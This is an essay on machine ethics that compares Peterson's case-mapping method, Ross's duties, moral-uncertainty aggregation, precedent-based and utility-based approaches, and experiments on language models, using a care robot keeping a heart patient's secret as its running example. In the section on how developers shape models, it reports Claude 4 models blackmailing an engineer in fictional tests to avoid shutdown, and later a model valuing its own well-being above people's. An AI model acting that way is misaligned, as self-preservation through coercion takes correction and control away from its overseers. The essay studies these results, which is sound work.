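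But the lottery is hard to reconcile with the dictum that like cases should be treated alike, which is supposed to give the method its force. If two patients were alike in every relevant respect, the robot might keep one patient's secret and disclose the other's. Peterson can say that this is equal treatment because both had the same chance. That is a fair defence when two patients need a hospital's only kidney, because one of them must go without, but the robot could keep both secrets.

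A utility maximiser would never need the coin, because a lottery can't have a higher expected utility than its best option. In the table at the start, silence scored 90 and telling the doctor scored 83.3, so a fair coin between them scores 86.65. Someone who thinks the coin is strictly better than either option must therefore reject expected utility or count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome.

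Shrader-Frechette makes a more basic complaint. Fossil-fuel companies appeal to costs and benefits, while climate scientists appeal to fairness, sustainability and precaution. She sees no reason to infer from this clash that halting climate change and failing to halt it are both somewhat wrong. The clash may show only that some people are mistaken, and she thinks a method for practical ethics should assess such conflicts instead of deriving a verdict from them. She also doubts that people can correct principles that nothing may override.

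Peterson could answer that two principles really clash only when both apply to a case, and that disagreement about which one applies isn't enough. But his maps can't always distinguish a clash from a disagreement. If every reviewer feels torn about the heart patient, the average ratings may put her case midway between autonomy and precaution. They may put it in the same place if half the reviewers are sure the case is about autonomy and the other half are sure it is about precaution. The reviewers think either choice is somewhat wrong in the first situation, but none of them thinks so in the second. The hospital can find out which situation it faces by looking at the individual ratings, and it should do so before it lets a robot choose at random.

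The best-known alternative comes from W. D. Ross, who argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that we have several basic duties, including duties to keep promises, to make amends, to help others and not to harm them. He called these duties "prima facie", meaning that each counts for or against an act but can give way to a weightier one. What a person ought to do, all things considered, depends on the balance of the duties in her situation. Ross offered no fixed ranking of the duties and no formula for weighing them, and thought that people must judge each case.

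If the danger to the heart patient is great enough, Ross would say that telling her doctor is simply right. The promise of secrecy still matters, so the robot, or the hospital on its behalf, should tell her what it did and try to make amends. Ross can therefore explain why she is owed an apology without concluding that every option was wrong. He can also say that one of two conflicting duties was much weaker than the other, which answers Shrader-Frechette's climate example better than appealing to degrees of wrongness does.

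A machine can't exercise the judgment Ross relies on, so its designers have to turn "weightier" into a procedure. That returns them to numerical weights, as in the system of Alcaraz and colleagues, or to a ranking built from precedents, as in Horty's. Horty's model may be the closest to Ross in spirit, since it records which duty prevailed in a given case but not by how much. Where no precedent applies, handing the decision to a nurse seems more faithful to Ross than using a lottery.

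### Values that may change

Principles can also conflict because people's values change over time. A hospital choosing a robot that will still be in use in ten years might expect patients by then to care less about medical privacy than patients do now. In 2023 Peterson proposed the expected centre of gravity principle as a reasonable compromise between present values and the values we expect people to hold later. He developed it for choices among future energy systems.

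This simplified example uses one scale and invented numbers. Suppose patients now rate the importance of medical privacy at 8 out of 10. The hospital thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the rating will stay at 8 and a 40 percent chance that it will fall to 3. The expected future rating is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. If present and future values count equally, the centre of gravity is their average, 7, and the hospital should choose a robot that suits that level of concern.

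The calculation has the form of an expected utility, with positions on a scale of values in place of utilities. It therefore needs similar information, including meaningful probabilities and distances between positions. It can also recommend a position that nobody holds or will hold. A compromise at 7 makes sense for a policy on how much to spend on privacy, but in a yes-or-no choice about whether to tell the doctor, a compromise may satisfy neither current nor future patients.

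The cause of the change matters too. If patients come to care less about privacy because medical records have become harder to misuse, the hospital has good reason to consider their new values. If they care less because robots have been reporting them for ten years and they have given up, the principle would let the hospital treat the effect of its past reporting as a reason to continue it. A designer has to judge which changes deserve weight, and can't get that judgment from an average.

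### Costs and benefits inside one region

One of Peterson's five principles, the cost-benefit principle, may reintroduce utilities. When a case falls in that principle's region of the map, someone has to add up the costs and benefits of every alternative.

Suppose the hospital must choose between two devices for its heart patients, and the map puts the choice in the cost-benefit region. A monitor costs 400 euros per patient and prevents a crisis in 2 percent of patients. A reminder system costs 50 euros per patient and prevents a crisis in 1 percent. If avoiding a crisis is worth 30,000 euros, the monitor's net benefit is 0.02 × 30,000 − 400 = 200 euros per patient and the reminder system's is 0.01 × 30,000 − 50 = 250 euros, so the reminder system is better. At 40,000 euros, the net benefits are 400 and 350 euros, and the monitor is better. The better choice changes at 35,000 euros, so the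 hospital can't apply the principle without deciding what avoiding a crisis is worth.

This is in effect an ex ante utility function measured in euros. So Peterson's claim that his method doesn't require anyone to ascribe utilities to outcomes is true of selecting a principle but not of applying this one. The exception is limited, because numbers are needed only for the costs and benefits of the options in cost-benefit cases. Nobody has to put a euro value on a betrayed confidence, as long as the map puts confidences under autonomy.

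Peterson's book also discusses whether cost-benefit principles are compatible with deontological constraints, and whether filters on the inputs or outputs of the analysis could represent those constraints. An output filter could discard an option that violates someone's rights, however large its net benefit. An input filter could exclude certain benefits, such as the pleasure a nosy neighbour gets from reading a patient's messages. Such filters would make the cost-benefit region resemble the mixed position on norms, in which a machine pursues a numerical goal within limits.

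### Giving weight to whole theories

Some philosophers treat moral conflict as another kind of uncertainty. If we don't know which ethical theory is correct, we can assign a probability to each and combine their recommendations. Peterson, by contrast, wants designers to avoid taking a stance on theories at all.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, give a formula that covers uncertainty about facts and theories together:

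u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c)

Here c is a possible situation, v is a moral theory that scores actions in each situation, and Pr(c, v) is the probability that c is the actual situation and v is the correct theory. The sum runs over every pair of situation and theory.

Suppose the care robot's designers think there is a 30 percent chance that the heart patient is in real danger. Independently of that, they give a probability of 60 percent to a theory on which only patients' welfare matters, and 40 percent to one on which only keeping confidences matters. Silence scores 0 on both. On the welfare theory, telling the doctor scores 10 if the danger is real and −1 if it isn't, for an average of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3. On the confidentiality theory it scores −x either way. The total for telling is then

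0.6 × 2.3 − 0.4x = 1.38 − 0.4x,

so the robot should tell the doctor if x is less than 3.45. But x states how bad a betrayal is according to one theory in units that belong to the other. Neither theory contains that exchange rate. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, and some think it has no solution.

A simpler rule is to follow the most probable theory, which here means telling the doctor whatever x is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this can be reckless. Somebody who gives a 49 percent probability to the view that a certain species has moral standing shouldn't impose massive harm on its members for a tiny human benefit. Ted Lockhart's rule rescales the theories so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same for each. With two options and two theories, each theory gives 1 to its favourite option and 0 to the other,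 so telling the doctor scores 0.6 and silence scores 0.4. The more probable theory always wins in such cases, which is the result that the rescaling was supposed to avoid. Some theories also can't be rescaled, because they sort acts into permitted and forbidden without specifying how wrong the forbidden ones are.

Peterson's map doesn't require designers to convert one theory's values into another's or to say how likely utilitarianism is to be true, because reviewers' similarity ratings place all the principles on one map with one measure of distance. This is an advantage, but distance measures how closely a case resembles a paradigm, not how bad a mistake would be. A robot that follows the nearest prototype behaves rather like someone who follows the most probable theory. If a case is slightly closer to autonomy than to precaution, autonomy governs it, even if a mistake about precaution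 could kill the patient and a mistake about autonomy would only annoy her. Reviewers may allow for this when they rate the case, but the method doesn't require them to.

Baum and Slavkovik also argue that designers cannot avoid moral theory by combining many people's judgments, because this only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often where nobody notices them. Their example is a program that must decide whether to remove a news post containing the famous photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack. Removing the post has one consideration in its favour, protecting children, and one against, the photograph's historical importance. Keeping it has two in its favour and one against. If an option needs at least two favourable considerations, only keeping the post is permissible. If any unfavourable consideration rules out an option, neither option is permissible. The considerations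 are the same in both cases, so a designer who picks one rule for technical convenience has also decided the moral question.

The criticism also applies to Peterson, because his maps average people's ratings and somebody has to choose the raters and the rule for combining distances. It doesn't refute the moderate thesis, because a rule for combining judgments is not a complete ethical theory. Patients may still dispute the rule as fiercely as they would a theory.

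Baum and Slavkovik think some decisions shouldn't go to a collective procedure. They draw on Amartya Sen's condition of liberalism, under which certain matters are for particular individuals to decide, whatever everyone else prefers. Sen proved that this condition can conflict with other attractive requirements on group decisions, so it can't hold everywhere. But Baum and Slavkovik find it especially plausible for personal devices and household robots, which may act for one user. The heart patient is competent and the risk is to her own heart, so the hospital should decide whether the choice is hers before it averages anyone's ratings of her case.

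## Cases, rules and utilities in language models

A hospital that built its care robot today would probably run it on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from an enormous number of documents and can hold conversations and operate software. Such a model can read precedents, norms or utilities, since engineers can write all three as text. Researchers have therefore begun to test some of the philosophers' claims about cases and utilities on language models.

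### How developers shape a model

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it on worked examples, such as conversations in which an assistant responds well. They also use reinforcement learning, giving each reply a score. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, Yale Journal of Law & Technology, 2025) describes two sources for these scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a "reward model" to predict which reply people would favour. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models, another AI compares the replies using a written list of principles. Whoever deploys the model can also supply text at the time of use, such as a hospital's rules or cases from its files.

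People supply rewards, written principles and worked examples in advance, so these belong to specification. Text supplied at the time of use belongs to both specification and computation, because the model processes it whenever it produces an answer. A written principle may also help to justify an answer, if the principle is sound and the answer follows from it. A high reward shows only that the annotators, or the AI that replaced them, would have liked the answer. To determine whether a utility function describes the model's choices, researchers have to observe those choices.

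A reward model is a separate program that developers use during training, and the finished language model normally answers without it. Rewards resemble utilities in that both are numbers that go up when things go better. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have utilities of their own, but warns against confusing these with the reward model.

Rewards also don't show what a model has learned, just as the nurses' silence didn't show whether they were following a norm or disliked phone calls. A model may therefore behave unexpectedly in settings that its training didn't cover. For example, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely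 of ordinary conversations, whereas the tests put the models in charge of software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on patterns from the text they had first learned to predict, which probably included science fiction about badly behaved AIs. The rewards had shaped how the models behaved in conversation without giving them a general ranking of outcomes to apply elsewhere.

### Collecting cases for a model

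In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose giving models judged cases to supplement written principles. They illustrate their four-step procedure with requests for legal advice.

1. Researchers collect a small set of "seed" cases. Feng and colleagues gathered 33, many of them from an online forum where people ask legal questions.
2. Experts discuss which facts affect how an AI should respond. Twenty legal experts did this in six online workshops.
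3. A language model writes new versions of each case by varying one of those facts.
4. Members of the public rate possible responses to each version for appropriateness and harm, and correct badly written cases.

In one seed case, the owner of a mobile game company asks what its legal strategy should be. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether any players were children and whether the company's advertisers collected data. GPT-4 then wrote three versions of the case. In one, the advertisers collect no data; in another, they collect data but keep it to themselves; and in the third, they share it with the company. Raters separately score five responses to each case, ranging from a warning that the request may break the rules to a detailed answer with legal facts.

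For the care robot, nurses and doctors might name competence and danger as relevant facts, and the language model could write versions of the heart patient's case with one, two, three or four missed doses. If most raters favour silence after two missed doses but disclosure after three, the hospital learns when people think the robot should disclose. This procedure also partly answers Shrader-Frechette's objection to unspecified similarity, because the experts name the respects in which cases should be compared. Feng and colleagues do not test whether such a repository improves a model's behaviour.

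Caputo argues that machine ethics should be grounded in cases, because precedents guide a model more specifically than abstract principles do. A developer who tells a model to be just leaves it to work out what "just" means from its training text. Caputo discusses an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model on little more than the principle that it should do what is good for humanity. The model did well, and detected harmful content better than one trained on human feedback. But the researchers worried that its interpretation of the principle would depend on language, era and the mix of training text. A set of just decisions gives "just" a more definite meaning, which the people who chose the decisions can inspect.

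Caputo also identifies the weak point in this argument. Any case is like any other in infinitely many ways, so a set of decisions doesn't determine how a model will extend them. In an example he cites from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a father takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave, but the boy can't tell from the act alone which features to copy. Feng and colleagues rely on experts to pick out the relevant features, but Caputo objects that this excludes people who see other features as relevant.

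Caputo would prefer that members of the public choose principles, that a language model write cases to illustrate them, and that people judge those cases and explain their verdicts. When people with different principles reach the same verdict, developers have the kind of agreement that Toulmin saw on his commission. When he wrote, Caputo knew of no language model trained on a case repository, so his claim that cases make a model more predictable was a forecast.

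### Deciding by precedent

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a way of using precedents that requires no training. Software converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the 15 past cases closest to the new one. A person or a language model then marks which of these cases apply as precedents, and the procedure derives the new decision from the decisions in those precedents.

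An embedding provides a similarity space without the work of building one from moral ratings, but it measures general similarity of meaning. Two reports about a skipped heart drug may lie very close together even if one patient is competent and the other is confused. The selection step is meant to catch such differences.

Chen and Zhang used two tasks. One was to predict whether moderators of a Reddit forum had kept or removed a comment. The other was to predict how toxic a particular group of people had rated a post, on a scale from 1 to 5. For comparison, other participants and the same kind of language model made the decisions using written rules. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with rules.

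| Whose decisions were the target | Gain when people decided | Gain when a language model decided |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Moderators of a forum on the coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderators of a forum on games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderators of "Am I the Asshole?" | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

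In the first four groups, the gains depended on making the precedents binding. Chen and Zhang also asked their human participants for their own decisions after they had gone through the retrieved cases, and these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with rules. On "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers to judge their conduct, only the free decisions were more accurate than those made with rules. Chen and Zhang suspect that this forum's moderators tolerate ambiguous posts, which leaves less for precedents to clarify. They couldn't run the same comparison with language models because the retrieved cases didn't all fit into a single prompt.

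These are large improvements, but a decision counted as accurate if it matched what the group had decided. The precedents came from the same records as the test cases, so they contained information about the group's unwritten habits that the published rules lacked. A hospital could use the method to make its robot behave more like its nurses, but the robot would also copy their mistakes.

### When past cases push the wrong way

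In Chen and Zhang's procedure, the language model only chose the precedents, and the decision followed from them. Many businesses use a looser procedure in which they show the model their policy and some similar past cases, then let it decide. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the facts of a past case or its recorded decision affects the result.

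The researchers paraphrased nine public policies on matters such as refunds and warranties, and wrote 310 requests. They kept the 65 close calls, which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one to three of four trials. For each close call, they changed a few facts to produce three near-copies that clearly deserved approval under the policy and three that clearly deserved denial. They then showed DeepSeek the original request alongside three copies of one kind, and varied whether the copies were labeled APPROVE, labeled DENY or left unlabeled.

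In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers missing amenities but not minor inconveniences. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six trials. It never approved it when shown three weak past claims marked DENY, such as one from guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour. When the same claims were marked APPROVE, it approved the request every time.

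Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek approved 51.5 percent without past cases. With them, its approval rates were as follows.

| What the three past cases deserved | Labelled DENY | No label | Labelled APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

Changing the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 33.6 points in the first row and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. This effect fell to 21.8 points when the model was told that past decisions might be wrong and to decide by the written criteria, but only to 29.1 when it was told not to rely on past decisions.

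Following the labels is partly reasonable by a lawyer's standards. If a guest who wasted the hot water got a refund, a guest whose host supplied too small a tank has a stronger claim, and treating like cases alike seems to require refunding him too. But a refund for a guest with no hot water at all doesn't settle whether a guest who had ten minutes of it should get one. DeepSeek's results fit this reasoning fairly well, since it approved most often after weak claims had succeeded and least often after strong ones had failed. However, DeepSeek's instructions were to apply the written criteria, and those earlier cases were exactly the ones with the wrong label, so a model that follows precedents this way will also extend their mistakes to new cases.

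The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Without labels, DeepSeek was less likely to approve the new request after seeing past cases that deserved approval than after seeing ones that deserved denial. When the past cases involved guests who had no water or whose host had cancelled, it described ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience.

Yao and colleagues then gave the same requests to three Claude models and three of OpenAI's GPT models. The table shows the percentage-point change in approval when the labels change from DENY to APPROVE, and when unlabelled cases that deserved approval replace unlabelled ones that deserved denial. The last column comes from a second set of near-copies, which differed from the request only in the facts that made it a close call.

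| Model | Effect of labels | Effect of facts | Effect of facts, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not detected) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not detected) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not detected) | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The labels had little average effect on the larger models, but the facts affected all six. With the second set, unlabelled cases that deserved approval also lowered approval in every model compared with a search that returned no cases.

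Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may infer from the strong cases what the new request lacks, or the strong cases may raise its standard for approval. To test which explanation was right, they compared requests that human annotators thought the policy favoured with requests they thought it didn't. For DeepSeek, the effect of the facts was about 25 points in both groups, so the comparison didn't favour either explanation.

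Either way, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes that showing a model past cases will make it treat like cases alike. DeepSeek approved the hot-water request in all six trials next to unlabelled weak claims and in none next to unlabelled strong ones, even though an unlabelled case contains no decision to be consistent with and so should not affect a request that the policy covers. Two heart patients with identical records could likewise receive different treatment because the search program found severe cases for one and mild cases for the other. Two missed doses may look trivial next to cases of patients who nearly died, and the robot would then say nothing about them.

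The study also found that correct precedents can lower a strong model's agreement with the annotators. With correctly labeled cases chosen by a search program, Claude Opus 5.5's agreement was 19.7 points lower than without any cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol's was 15.4 points lower. Chen and Zhang's results seem to conflict with this because the two studies used different standards of correctness. Yao's annotators worked from the written policy alone, so a model that ignored precedents had an advantage. Chen and Zhang measured agreement with a group's past practice, which precedents reveal even when the rules don't, as is often the case.

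The sizes of these effects may not carry over to ordinary records. The researchers selected requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, and used an AI assistant to help write both the requests and the near-copies. In another experiment, where DeepSeek saw near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the labels fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, too small to detect reliably, and the effect of the facts fell from 30.3 to 16.7. A hospital's files will seldom contain three near-copies of the current patient's case. But hospitals most need precedents for close calls, and a good search program will look for the nearest cases it can find.

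The results also count against Caputo's forecast, at least for cases that are merely shown to a model. The cases strongly influenced the models, but often not in the direction that the person who chose them would expect.

### Verdicts with and without reasons

Training a model on cases differs from showing it cases when it is used. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training to try to stop Claude's misbehaviour in the fictional tests. The tests gave a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 used the unethical way in 22 percent of trials.

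The researchers first generated tens of thousands of situations like those in the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15 percent. They then generated new responses to such situations under an instruction that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethical obligations, and removed the instruction before training. These transcripts also showed the right actions, but they included more of the reasons for them. The rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

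But training on situations like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of conduct. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can remove the visible misbehaviour without fixing the underlying problem.

Another set of training data did better. It consists of conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule for a good end, and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant has no tools and faces no temptation itself, so the conversations look quite unlike the tests. Training on three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like situations, and the resulting model did best on the audits.

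Written principles also helped. Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should behave and why. The researchers trained a model on texts that discussed this document and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate in the test fell from 65 to 19 percent, although neither the texts nor the stories were aimed at blackmail.

The advice conversations are themselves cases, since each describes a situation and a response to it, with reasons, so this result is not simply a victory of principles over cases. A large number of verdicts from a narrow range of situations, with little explanation, did badly. Horty's reason model, which records reasons, is meant to improve on that kind of file, and the drop from 15 to 3 percent suggests that reasons matter for training as well as for law. The finding counts against a hospital's plan to collect five thousand confidentiality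 verdicts and train a robot to reproduce them.

Principles did contribute to the advice conversations. Claude wrote a first response to each dilemma, then compared it with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. The best cases were therefore ones that Claude had corrected against stated principles. This fits reflective equilibrium better than it fits a method that takes verdicts as fixed. It also counts somewhat against the moderate value alignment thesis, but does not refute it, because a company can write a constitution without adopting a complete ethical theory.

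The experiments didn't test case-based methods that use a public panel's judgments or have a model consult precedents when it decides. They tested conduct that nearly everyone condemns, so they provide little evidence about closely balanced cases such as the heart patient's. Responses with more reasoning may also have been better in other ways, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They mainly used small and mid-sized Claude models, although Anthropic has used the techniques in every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5.

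### Do the models' choices fit a utility function anyway?

None of this training gives a model an explicit utility function, but its choices might still fit one. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each of 23 language models which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

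They then looked for utilities that would predict these choices. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose "the robot keeps the secret" has a mean of 1.0, "the robot tells the doctor" has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.32. The difference in means is 0.8 and the square root of 0.64 is also 0.8, so the model should choose secrecy Φ(1), or about 84 percent, of the time.

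Such utilities predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes produced circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A), compared with the 25 percent expected from coin tosses. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results, as expected utility requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

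The fitted utilities revealed trade-offs that developers probably did not intend. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. An auditor could hardly have found these trade-offs by reading the model's written principles. Mazeika and colleagues also showed that developers can change such utilities. They used census data to simulate an assembly of citizens, recorded the simulated citizens' choices between outcomes, and trained a model to choose the same way. This training reduced the model's political bias. The training data were again judged comparisons, which the utilities summarised.

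A utility function can be fitted to almost anything, as philosophers often reply, if one may redescribe each option to suit the choice. Mazeika and colleagues kept the descriptions fixed. Their 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and two numbers per outcome cannot match an arbitrary pattern of choices across those pairs. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and smaller sets of outcomes, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices held back from the fitting.

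However, the method itself builds in some coherence. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time once the researchers average over both orders, so they count it as indifferent when it is responding to the layout of the question. And because the model has to pick one of the two outcomes, it can't show that it has no ranking of them. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model may answer decisively only because it has to choose one.

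Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar devised a harder test in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took outcomes from the original study and wrote seven versions of each, forming a ladder from least to most attractive. One ladder might run from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. If a model prefers some version to an unrelated outcome, it should also prefer every better version to that outcome. They compared each of 100 ladders with 30 other outcomes and counted how often a model's preference for the versions on the ladder never fell as they improved.

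| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Even in the best of these results, a quarter of the comparisons contain at least one reversal. Each full reversal is a cycle in which the model prefers a cure to a partial treatment, the partial treatment to some other outcome, and that outcome to the cure. The largest model was not the most coherent, and letting a model reason before it answered helped more than making it larger.

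The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, because a single dip from 50 to 48 percent makes a whole ladder fail. The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to. Three outcomes picked at random from 500 will usually differ widely in attractiveness, so circles should be rare. Neighbouring steps on a ladder differ only slightly, so small inconsistencies show up there. A utility function may therefore be a good rough summary of a model's choices but a poor guide to fine distinctions. A robot needs those distinctions when a patient's case is on the border between silence and disclosure.

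Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the fitted utilities affect what a model does. They had models write essays, grant proposals and other texts for an imaginary competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. If models act on their utilities, they should write better when the prize is an outcome they rank highly. Judges who didn't know the prize favoured those texts 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers urged the models to try hard, the judges favoured the resulting texts 76.8 percent of the time.

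The models may have shown no difference because they were conscientious, just as a good translator doesn't work worse for a charity she likes less. But the null result still undermines the inference that a model has a goal because it has a ranking. The models did write worse when the prize was plainly harmful, so they were not entirely indifferent to consequences. Other studies also find gaps between what models choose in questionnaires and what they do. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), one found only moderate coherence in models' actual choices, and another found that their behaviour often diverges from the values they report.

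A designer might still want a language model to estimate someone else's utilities, such as how much the heart patient values her privacy. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates agree with one another. Suppose a model estimates that a patient would pay 40 euros for a monitor and 25 for a reminder system. It should also estimate that she would accept 15 euros to swap the monitor for the reminder system. If it answers 30, the three figures fit no single utility function of the kind the designer needs. Ford and colleagues conclude that one utility function can't faithfully summarise the judgments they collected. A robot that relied on such estimates could reach different decisions about the same patient depending on which questions its engineers asked.
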